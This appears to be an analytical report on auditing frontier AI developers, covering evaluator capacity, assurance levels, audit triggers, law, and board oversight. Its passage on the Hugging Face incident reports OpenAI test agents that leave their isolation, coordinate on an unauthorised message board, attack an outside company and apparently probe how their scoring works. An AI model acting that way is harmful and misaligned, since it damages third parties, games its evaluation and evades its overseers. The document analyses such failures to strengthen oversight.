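Money seems to be a smaller constraint than staff or access, at least for METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit at their lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000, so that sum would pay for about 120 to 240 audits, and there are only a handful of leading developers. METR also uses the money for research and may spend it over several years, but even doubling it would not end the shortage of qualified people and access. The evaluators are still tiny compared with the companies. The reported price for Goodfire alone is about 70 times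 what METR raised.

METR does not accept payment from developers for its assessments, though it lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as having provided access and free use of their models. Refusing payment avoids the problem in Gujarat, where auditors depended for fees on the factories that chose them. However, CNA reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI decide who reviews them, and an evaluator that takes no money can still lose its access.

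### Levels of assurance

An audit report is easier to interpret if readers know what the auditors took on trust. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels that indicate this. At the lowest two, auditors still largely assume that the company is honest. They rely less on that assumption at the higher levels, and the top level is continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to mislead them.

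Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. They don't expect anyone to reach the highest level soon.

The scale helps compare the new programmes, although the companies don't grade them this way. Apollo's access to training records goes well beyond relying on OpenAI's own statements. However, the second level assumes representative samples, and OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may interview, so the interviews don't provide a representative sample of staff opinion. METR's team at Anthropic can find its own documents and people, which makes its samples better. It still can't see model architecture or customer data, so it would miss a problem that shows up only there.

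An audit can have a high level but a narrow scope. Apollo could examine its four claims very thoroughly while nobody examined how OpenAI protects its model weights. An overseer would need to know both the level and the scope of every audit, and a company will prefer to advertise whichever is more flattering.

The levels also affect how to divide expert time. An auditor with 4,000 hours could give ten companies a light audit of 400 hours each, or two companies a deep audit of 2,000 hours each. The light audits would catch companies that keep poor records or ignore their own procedures, but would be nearly useless against a company that prepared its documents for the visit. The light audits are therefore the better use of the hours if the main worry is carelessness, and the deep audits are better if it is concealment.

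### What sets off an audit

METR's recent work includes audits with several different triggers.

| Trigger | Examples |
|---|---|
| Calendar | Assessment of four developers in February and March 2026; reviews of Anthropic's February and August 2026 risk reports |
| Model launch | Evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before release; review of the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 |
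| Capability threshold | The study of Anthropic's research pace comes closest |
| Incident | Investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face |

The two exercises on monitoring systems don't fit any of these triggers neatly. METR and the companies simply agreed to them.

Outside testing has usually been triggered by a launch, so the developer sets the timetable and testers arrive when it is least willing to accept delay. SecureBio, for example, had four days with Astra. A model may also have been in use inside the company for months before its launch.

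METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a fixed period, from 16 February to 16 March, regardless of what the companies were releasing. It assesses the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. All four companies took part, and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. In a later progress report, METR (2026) argues that regular assessments of a whole company are much more promising for this kind of risk than assessments of one model at its launch. METR was describing its own project to its funders, so it had reason to be enthusiastic, but its reasoning is sound for models that a company uses internally before selling them.

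A fixed audit schedule also partly solves the problem of commitment. METR could keep the schedule but choose at random which weeks of logs to read, making it harder for developers to prepare for a known window.

Capability thresholds would bring in experts just as a model became more dangerous, but someone has to measure when the model crosses the threshold. If a law required an audit once a developer's progress reached twice its old rate, lawyers could argue for months over whether Anthropic qualified, because METR's benchmark estimate for the company runs from 1.5 to 2.8. An audit should therefore start well below the level at which the developer has to act. Setting the audit trigger at 1.5 and the duty to act at 2 would give experts time to determine whether the developer had reached the higher threshold.

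According to McCandlish, METR and Anthropic began their study earlier in the year because they expected progress to keep accelerating. The study was closer to an early audit than to one started by an automatic trigger, and it depended on Anthropic's willingness to take part.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from that test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI took four more days to find that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

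The automated evaluation had caused the incident, and the victim was the first to raise the alarm publicly. An auditor that waits for incidents depends on someone noticing them and tracing them to the right developer. If the agents had attacked a company with weaker security staff, the attack might have gone unnoticed and never been investigated.

METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, a little over six weeks after the attack ended. The investigators found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Reading all the messages and files at one a minute would take nearly 1,200 hours, three times the budget in the invented case. In an investigation of this size, software has to do much of the searching, while experts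 spend their time deciding what to search for and what the results mean.

METR's most useful conclusion was that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring software worked, rather than to steal the test answers. A developer could guard against theft by locking up the answer key. But if the agents were trying to find out how they were scored, any test with a hidden scorer might provoke the same behaviour, and the developer would have to look at what its training rewards.

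An automated score could not have established the agents' motive. It would have recorded whether they completed their task, and perhaps that they left the permitted area. But METR's conclusion rests on what the agents wrote, and an AI agent's written reasoning may leave out part of what drives its behaviour, so METR seems right to call the motive only apparent.

In the terms of the incentive models, this was a lower-tailed audit, and it shows why such audits are popular. Everyone could see that something had gone wrong, OpenAI had every reason to cooperate, and there was a definite event to explain. But the audit came too late to protect Hugging Face. OpenAI also had little chance of hiding the event by then, so the investigation is weak evidence of how cooperative a developer would be about an incident that only its own staff knew of.

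There may be many more such events. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. That is an allegation, and the incidents surely differ in seriousness. But if each took as many hours to investigate as the small exercise on OpenAI's monitoring, all 80 would take about 19,000 expert hours, or some twelve people working for a year. An auditor would have to choose among them, and should pick the worst and probably a few that seem minor, in case the developer has underrated those.

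Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, began that exercise on 21 July, the day after OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, though the timing may be a coincidence. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes it as a pilot of embedded evaluation. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and only a broad summary was made public. The evaluators worked under escort on devices that never left the building. Unlike METR at Anthropic, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

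### A review that followed no incident

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best comparison, because the company publishes these reports regularly and no failure prompted the reviews. In May 2026, two months before the attack, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low.

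The main problem was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions, because people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. METR also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before the stage the report was concerned with.

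The reviewers relied on more than the public text. The report drew on non-public evidence, such as internal evaluations and monitoring for signs of acceleration, and METR had seen some of it through other collaborations. METR had also interviewed key employees for an earlier review in October 2025. No benchmark would have revealed the flaw, because it was in Anthropic's reasoning about evidence it already had.

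The August report got a similar review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains what access to the private version added. Anthropic had stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

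The public statement was technically accurate, because a factor of 1.97 is less than 2, but it would have misled readers. Only someone who had read both versions could know this.

These reviews found weak arguments and incomplete disclosure at a company whose results looked acceptable, which is some support for auditing good results as well as bad ones. That support is limited because Anthropic volunteered for the reviews, and a company that invites criticism may have less to hide than one that doesn't. It is also not known whether the May review made the company more careful. The review evidently didn't fix everything, since the August report had a related weakness.

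METR's investigation of the attack and its reviews of risk reports served different purposes. After the attack, METR explained a failure that had already harmed someone. In the reviews, it warned that a company might be closer to a dangerous capability than its public statements implied, while there was still time to prepare. The investigation made a better story, but that alone is not a reason to spend most of the experts' time on incidents.

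### What the law fixes and what it leaves open

All the audits so far depended on the developers' consent. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to enforce cooperation under the European Union's AI Act. It can demand information from companies that provide general-purpose models. If the information is insufficient, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model and its source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

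The Act lets the Commission evaluate a model when information is missing or there are signs of serious risk, particularly a formal alert from a panel of scientists. It does not set how often evaluations should happen, so the Commission will in effect audit after bad results. The Commission does not have to examine a model whose paperwork is complete and whose test results raise no concerns.

A voluntary code of practice under the Act goes further. Developers that sign it agree to bring in independent external evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. A shortage of experts can therefore excuse a developer from external evaluation. Developers are also expected to update their own reports on their most capable models at least every six months in most circumstances, but this schedule doesn't cover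 outside audits.

The code calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access, which could mean anything from questioning a finished model to examining its weights and internal documents. Questioning the model may be enough for a minor update, but it clearly isn't for a new model with unfamiliar abilities. Because "appropriate" is vague, the developer can still argue that questioning is enough in that case.

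California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The law may still put some pressure on a company whose competitors all report more outside involvement.

Two other Californian bills, both from 2025, would regulate auditors. AB 1405, in the version the state Assembly passed, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state, set standards for their conduct and create a way to report misconduct. It would not require developers to have audits. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it, would let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and each organisation would propose its own approach to auditing for the attorney general to approve.

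None of these measures sets how often experts must audit a developer. Leaving this to a regulator's discretion has advantages. Factory inspectors in Gujarat, for example, chose their targets better than a lottery did. But a new AI regulator has no comparable experience, and discretion makes it easy to stop auditing developers whose results look good. A law could set a modest minimum, say one expert audit a year for each leading developer, and leave the regulator free to add more. This minimum would do little unless the law also specified what auditors are allowed to see.

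### Licensed private verifiers

SB 813 is one of several proposals for government-licensed private verifiers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, developed an early version in which companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. The government would judge these regulators by their results instead of writing every technical rule itself.

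The case for private verifiers starts with the shortage of experts. Stein and colleagues think that a public body might need hundreds of specialists, and governments struggle to match what AI companies pay. Private verifiers could offer better salaries, hire faster and update their methods without waiting for new legislation. Steady demand for licensed audits would also give people a reason to train as auditors. Several verifiers might try different methods, so regulators could see which worked.

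The first objection to licensed verifiers is that developers choose them. A developer will be tempted to pick the most lenient verifier that still has a licence, and a verifier that depends on a few large clients has a financial reason not to fail one. The threat of losing a licence may not prevent this, since Gujarat's auditors faced the same threat and still reported falsely. With only a handful of leading developers, there may also be too little business for verifiers to compete on quality.

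Legal protection for certified developers makes the verifier's accuracy even more important. Suppose a safety measure costs a developer 10 and cuts the chance of an accident from 3% to 1%, and a court would award 1,000 in damages for an accident. The developer expects to pay 30 in damages without the measure and a total of 20 with it (10 for the measure and 10 in damages), so it takes the measure.

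Now suppose a certificate protects the developer from the whole award, and every developer that takes the measure gets one. Taking the measure costs 10. Skipping it costs nothing if the verifier doesn't notice, and 30 on average if the verifier refuses the certificate. If the verifier catches a share q of the developers that skip the measure, skipping costs 30q on average, which is less than 10 when q is below a third. A verifier that misses more than two-thirds of these developers would therefore leave the public worse off than if there were no certificates.

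The threshold is lower if the certificate gives only partial protection. SB 813's original draft offered certified developers a defence against only some injury claims. A licensing authority could also re-check the verifiers' work and assign them to developers, as in the Gujarat reform. With those safeguards, private verification could add a lot of expert capacity. The authority would then need a few very good auditors of its own, probably from the same small group of people the verifiers are trying to hire.

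## Managers and boards: what they pass on and what they act on

An auditor inside an AI developer gets much of its information from the company's managers and staff, and its findings change nothing until somebody with authority acts on them. In most companies, that authority belongs to the board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. But the board meets only occasionally and gets most of its information from the chief executive, whom it oversees.

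### Why a stricter board may hear less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive. An executive who tells the board about a problem gets better advice, but also gives the board a reason to interfere. A more independent board is more likely to interfere, so the executive tells it less. Shareholders may prefer a board that is friendly to management, because it hears about more problems.

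Auditors face a milder version of this problem. An auditor with a right to the company's documents can read them whether or not the executives like it, but depends on people choosing to speak to learn about worries that nobody has written down.

### A chief executive with a private AI adviser

Ferreira and Li (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, which they revised in August 2026, ask what happens when the executive can get advice from AI instead. Their model concerns company boards in general. It contains no AI safety risks and no outside auditors, so it can only suggest what might happen at an AI developer. It works as follows:

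1. Shareholders decide how independent the board will be, and the company offers the executive a bonus for success.
2. The executive works to find an opportunity, such as a possible takeover, and tries to assess it. Without AI, the assessment is right half the time. She then checks it, so she knows whether she has failed.
3. If she has failed, she can ask the board for help, privately ask an AI system, or keep quiet.
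4. The board decides whether to replace her.

In Ferreira and Li's model, an executive who asks for help admits that she has failed. She then has a one in three chance of solving the next problem alone, while a new hire has a one in two chance, so a tough board replaces her. A weak board is too close to her to dismiss her. Ferreira and Li measure monitoring by the probability that the board is tough.

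To see how AI changes this, suppose that a solved problem earns the company 100, the executive loses 3 by making an effort, and keeping her job is worth 6 to her. Suppose also that the board can solve 40% of the problems she can't solve.

Without AI, a bonus of 6 is just enough to make her work, because she has a 50% chance of earning it alone. If she fails, asking the board gives her a 40% chance of the bonus, worth 2.4, but puts a job worth 6 at risk. She will ask only if the chance of a tough board is at most 2.4/6, or 40%. Shareholders could make her accept a tougher board by paying a bigger bonus, but here that would cost more than the better replacements would bring in.

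If the manager has an AI system that solves a tenth of the problems that defeat her, the board's help is worth less to her, because it raises her chance of the bonus by only 30 percentage points compared with asking the AI. The AI also gives her another way to earn the bonus, so a bonus of about 5.5 is enough to make her work. With that bonus, asking the board is worth only about 1.6 to her, and she will accept at most a 27% chance of a tough board.

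| Who has AI, and what it does | Bonus | Chance of a tough board |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6.0 | 40% |
| The executive; it solves a tenth of the problems that defeat her | 5.5 | 27% |
| The executive; it also raises her own success rate from 1/2 to 2/3 | 4.3 | 21% |
| Both; as in the second row, and the board now solves 50% | 5.5 | 36% |
| Both; as in the second row, and the board now solves 54% | 5.5 | 40% |

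With the numbers Ferreira and Li use in their charts, their formula gives a fall from 50% to 28%. The executive is no better off, because her safer job comes with lower pay. Shareholders lose if the AI only replaces the board's advice, because weak executives stay longer. They gain overall if it makes the executive better at her own work, even though monitoring falls in that case too.

In the model, the executive never uses the AI in place of the board, because shareholders have already made the board friendly enough for her to consult. Merely having the option to use AI weakens monitoring, so a company couldn't detect the problem by counting how often its executives consult AI.

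### When directors have AI too

If AI helps both sides equally, monitoring still falls. In the table, AI adds ten percentage points both to the share of problems the executive can solve without the board and to the share the board can solve, but the chance of a tough board recovers only to 36%. The board's advantage over the AI is back to 40 points, but the bonus is still smaller, so the executive has less to gain from asking. The board would have to improve by 14 points to restore the original 40%. If AI has also improved the executive's own work, as in the third row, the board would have to improve by 26 points, to solving 66% of the problems.

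Executives at an AI developer can use unreleased models and probably know better than the directors how to get good answers from them. The directors therefore seem unlikely to have such a strong technical advantage.

Directors might instead use AI to discover problems themselves. Ferreira and Li find that this makes no difference in their model. A board that discovers a problem also helps to solve it, so the executive ends up in the same position as if she had reported it. The result would change if the board could prove that she had concealed the problem and penalise her for it, which their model rules out.

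Auditors may be able to supply that proof. If they could show from decision logs that an executive knew about a failed safeguard and kept it from the board, concealment would become riskier. In the example, suppose that proof of concealment led to the executive losing her job one time in five. At the same bonus, she would then accept a 20-percentage-point higher chance of a tough board. It may therefore be worth an auditor's time to establish both the fault and who knew about it and when.

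The model's results also depend on assuming that the board acts as one person, that its advice is always better than the AI's, that the company can't observe or prevent the executive's use of AI, and that severance pay is capped. Without the cap, shareholders could offer the executive enough severance to accept the risk of dismissal, and then have a fully tough board whenever monitoring was worthwhile.

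Ferreira and Li don't test their predictions, but they cite research that makes their starting point plausible. In one international survey, AI use by top executives grew by more than 50% in 2025. In experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), people who could see an AI answer largely stopped saying "I don't know". They answered more questions, were right less often and became more confident. An executive who reacted this way would stop asking even a friendly board for help.

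### Looking where concealment pays

Bisin, Gottardi and Rampini (2008), in *Managerial Hedging and Portfolio Monitoring*, study managers who secretly cancel out their own incentives. Suppose a manager earns 100 in a good year and 40 in a bad one. If the manager signs a contract to pay a bank 30 in a good year and receive 30 from it in a bad one, the manager gets 70 either way and no longer has a financial reason to work hard. Shareholders can pay to inspect the manager's investments, but if they find such a contract, they can seize only what it pays out.

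The hidden contract pays only in bad years, so there is nothing to seize in a good year and the best policy is to inspect only after poor results. Dye's model led to the same policy, but its audits reveal an employee's effort rather than hidden investments.

This reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion for safety findings. A manager who suppresses a warning usually gains when the product launches on time and looks successful. An auditor would therefore do better to look for suppressed warnings after smooth launches, and for hidden insurance against failure after bad results.

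Bisin and colleagues also find that after a bad year, inspected managers should get less pay than uninspected ones, even if the inspectors find nothing, because the higher pay for uninspected managers makes them less inclined to hedge. Since this pay gap affects honest managers too, they also dislike inspection, so a board shouldn't treat a manager's reluctance to be audited as a sign of guilt.

### Monitors who give up

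Monitors can lose motivation too. In *Monitoring with Career Concerns* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2020), a monitor is either good, and sometimes catches misconduct, or bad, and never does. Nobody knows which, including the monitor. A good monitor can also lose its skill if it stops investing in that skill.

For example, suppose a monitor has a 60% chance of being good, and a good monitor has a 50% chance of catching continuing misconduct each year. The chance that the monitor is good falls to 43% after one year without a detection, 27% after two and 16% after three. The manager becomes bolder, and the monitor has less reason to keep its skills up. Eventually the monitor stops trying and the manager can misbehave at little risk, so discouraging the monitor is part of what the manager gains from misconduct.

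In this model, a monitor with an excellent reputation also neglects its skills, because it earns a reward only by catching misbehavior and nobody dares to misbehave. Marinovic and Szydlowski propose term limits, which replace the monitor before a manager can benefit from discouraging it. In an extension of the model, long-serving monitors who have caught nothing start taking bribes to hide what they find.

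Replacing auditors regularly is harder when there are few to choose from. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026). Secretly including models with planted flaws in an auditor's caseload might achieve some of the same benefit, because a good auditor could then be rewarded for finding the flaws even when the company behaves well.

In the model, the monitor can see that misconduct is taking place and lacks only the evidence to punish it. Olken's auditors in Indonesia were in roughly that position. An auditor who can't tell whether a company is honest has less reason to be discouraged by a clean year, because there may have been nothing to find.

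### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees may know things that neither executives nor auditors have noticed, but they could lose their jobs for speaking up. On 8 October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, published a letter saying that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Two of the three had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact at the company.

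The researchers' accounts appear in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, and gave him no details and nothing in writing. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he adds that talking to METR was his job, and that he believes OpenAI really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

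OpenAI rejects this version. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it says a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It also says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

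Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is normal but prevents outsiders from checking the company's account. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

The dismissals could still discourage other employees, even if OpenAI's account is correct. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with an auditor are safe. CNBC quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues worry about searches of their personal phones, though this is a second-hand report from one side of the dispute. Written rules on what employees may tell auditors would help, because both employees and the company could use them to show whether someone had complied.

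### Internal auditors

An internal audit department gives employees a way to raise problems without sending confidential material outside the company. Large companies and banks have had such departments for decades. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how one might work at an AI developer. The head of the department would report directly to the board, which would approve the department's plan of work. The department would have broad access to internal information, and it could employ its own staff, hire outside specialists or do both.

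| What internal auditors examine | Examples | How quickly findings go out of date | Expertise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Dangerous abilities, reliability of filters | Quickly | Scarce AI safety specialists |
| Surrounding systems | Access controls, logs, protection of model weights | More slowly | Mostly ordinary IT and security auditing |
| Governance | Release decisions, safety committees, who can overrule whom | Slowest | Established governance auditing |

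This division could save scarce experts' time. An ordinary auditor can check whether the right committee approved a release, leaving AI specialists to judge whether the committee had sound evidence. Gomez and colleagues note that leading developers release a major model about every 110 days. A yearly audit of models would miss most releases, but a yearly audit of the approval procedure might be frequent enough.

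Internal auditors still depend on the company for their pay and careers. Gomez and colleagues accept that this weakens their independence, and cite earlier concerns about preserving it at fast-moving, founder-led companies. Reporting to the board helps only if the board can protect the auditors from the executives they criticise.

The European Union's code of practice creates some demand for this work. Developers that sign it must make someone responsible for assessing whether they manage serious risks adequately, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code lets them choose who does the assessment.

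### What the law expects of directors

Directors also have legal reasons to read the reports. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where a line of cases beginning with *Caremark* sets out directors' duty of oversight. The law professor Pierluigi Matera explains in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that directors can be liable if they fail to set up any system for reporting risks to them, or set one up and then consciously ignore it. Liability requires bad faith either way, so a board that tried honestly and failed is not liable. Courts look more closely when the risk is central to the company's business, as model safety surely is for an AI developer.

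Because of this duty, it matters who receives an audit report. Matera points out that a board can't consciously disregard a warning that never existed, and directors may be in much the same position if a warning reaches only a manager. But if a written finding is addressed to the board, directors who took no action on it would be creating evidence against themselves.

Companies increasingly use AI to decide which warnings reach the board. Matera argues that the legal standard stays the same, but that signs of a faulty monitoring system can themselves be warnings. If the number of alerts falls while complaints from whistleblowers rise, the board should find out whether the software still works. An expert who tests the monitoring system can therefore put directors on notice about a class of missed problems. METR did this kind of testing in small exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI.

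The duty is still a weak protection for the public. Directors owe it to the company and its shareholders, and lawsuits usually follow only after harm has occurred. Liability also requires bad faith, so a slow, overworked or badly informed board will often escape it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to four layers of control:

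- Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, including whether they hack other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that oversees the work.

According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the committee is to "receive reports from" both the internal teams and the external auditors, and to ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify. This would give auditors a recipient outside management. The accord would be even more useful if it required auditors to deliver their reports directly to the committee, because a committee that gets only management's summary could miss the main point.

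The accord's four pledges include no deadline for fixing a problem and no rule against releasing a model in the meantime. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company could keep the pledges with either a thorough or a quick yearly examination, and the public might not be able to tell which it had chosen.

CNBC reports that in September California's governor signed bills on private verifiers and a registry of AI auditors. A registry could eventually strengthen the auditors' position if the state also required them to report their most serious findings to a public body, so that a board couldn't simply ignore those findings.

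### Who can delay a release

OpenAI already has a board committee with authority over releases, the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. According to OpenAI, company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee can delay a release until they have dealt with its concerns. Fortune (2025) reported that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has the right to attend all meetings of the for-profit company's board and to see the information that board gets about safety decisions.

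The committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, cites Kolter's court testimony that the committee formally asked for a delay twice. He said its requests for more information had also caused delays many other times, and that nobody had resisted. The public doesn't know which models were involved or what worried the committee, so it is hard to tell whether these were serious interventions or short postponements.

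Not For Private Gain recounts what happened at OpenAI in the months before the Hugging Face attack. As early as May, a team noticed that agents were using an improvised message board. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July, four days before the attack. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this in time. If it didn't, its power to stop a release was no help. The agents also did the damage during internal testing, before there was any release to delay.

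A board's formal powers can also be hard to use. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them, but he returned within days, after staff protested. In Ferreira and Li's terms, this was a weak board that had looked tough.

Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified in Elon Musk's 2026 lawsuit against the company that the board had been extremely concerned about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Asked about directors' accusations of dishonesty, Altman mostly asked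 for the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of them (Gold and Delouya, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, 2026). The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but the case was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit structure, so the verdict doesn't show whose account of these events was right.

### How many findings a board can handle

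Directors' time is limited even when they have all the information and authority they need. Ferreira and Li assume in their model that a board busy giving advice neglects its routine compliance work. OpenAI's committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff for overseeing the company, though it may have staff that OpenAI hasn't disclosed. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who worked on AI standards for the US government, to its board and the committee, and says he will also observe meetings of the for-profit board. His appointment adds expertise and another person to oversee the company, but doesn't replace full-time staff.

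If five directors on a committee each have ten hours a month for safety (an invented figure), and a serious finding takes each of them an hour to read and discuss, the committee can handle ten findings a month. If embedded evaluators, internal auditors and monitoring software together produce 40, either each finding gets 15 minutes or someone has to choose which ten the directors see.

If managers choose which findings reach the board's committee, they control what the board learns, even if the auditors have full access and nobody has hidden a document. The committee would do better to employ two or three people of its own to sort the findings and check that the company has fixed the earlier ones. This takes skilled staff away from audits. But if the committee already has as many findings as it can handle, hiring more auditors or running better automated evaluations will mostly add to the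 findings waiting for review.

Auditors can also make the directors' job easier. Reading a report as long as the 61-page one OpenAI received on its monitoring systems could take up much of the time a director has for safety that month. The auditors could put any finding serious enough to delay a release on the first page, with the evidence and the date by which the committee has to decide. They could then send that page to the committee and the chief executive at the same time.
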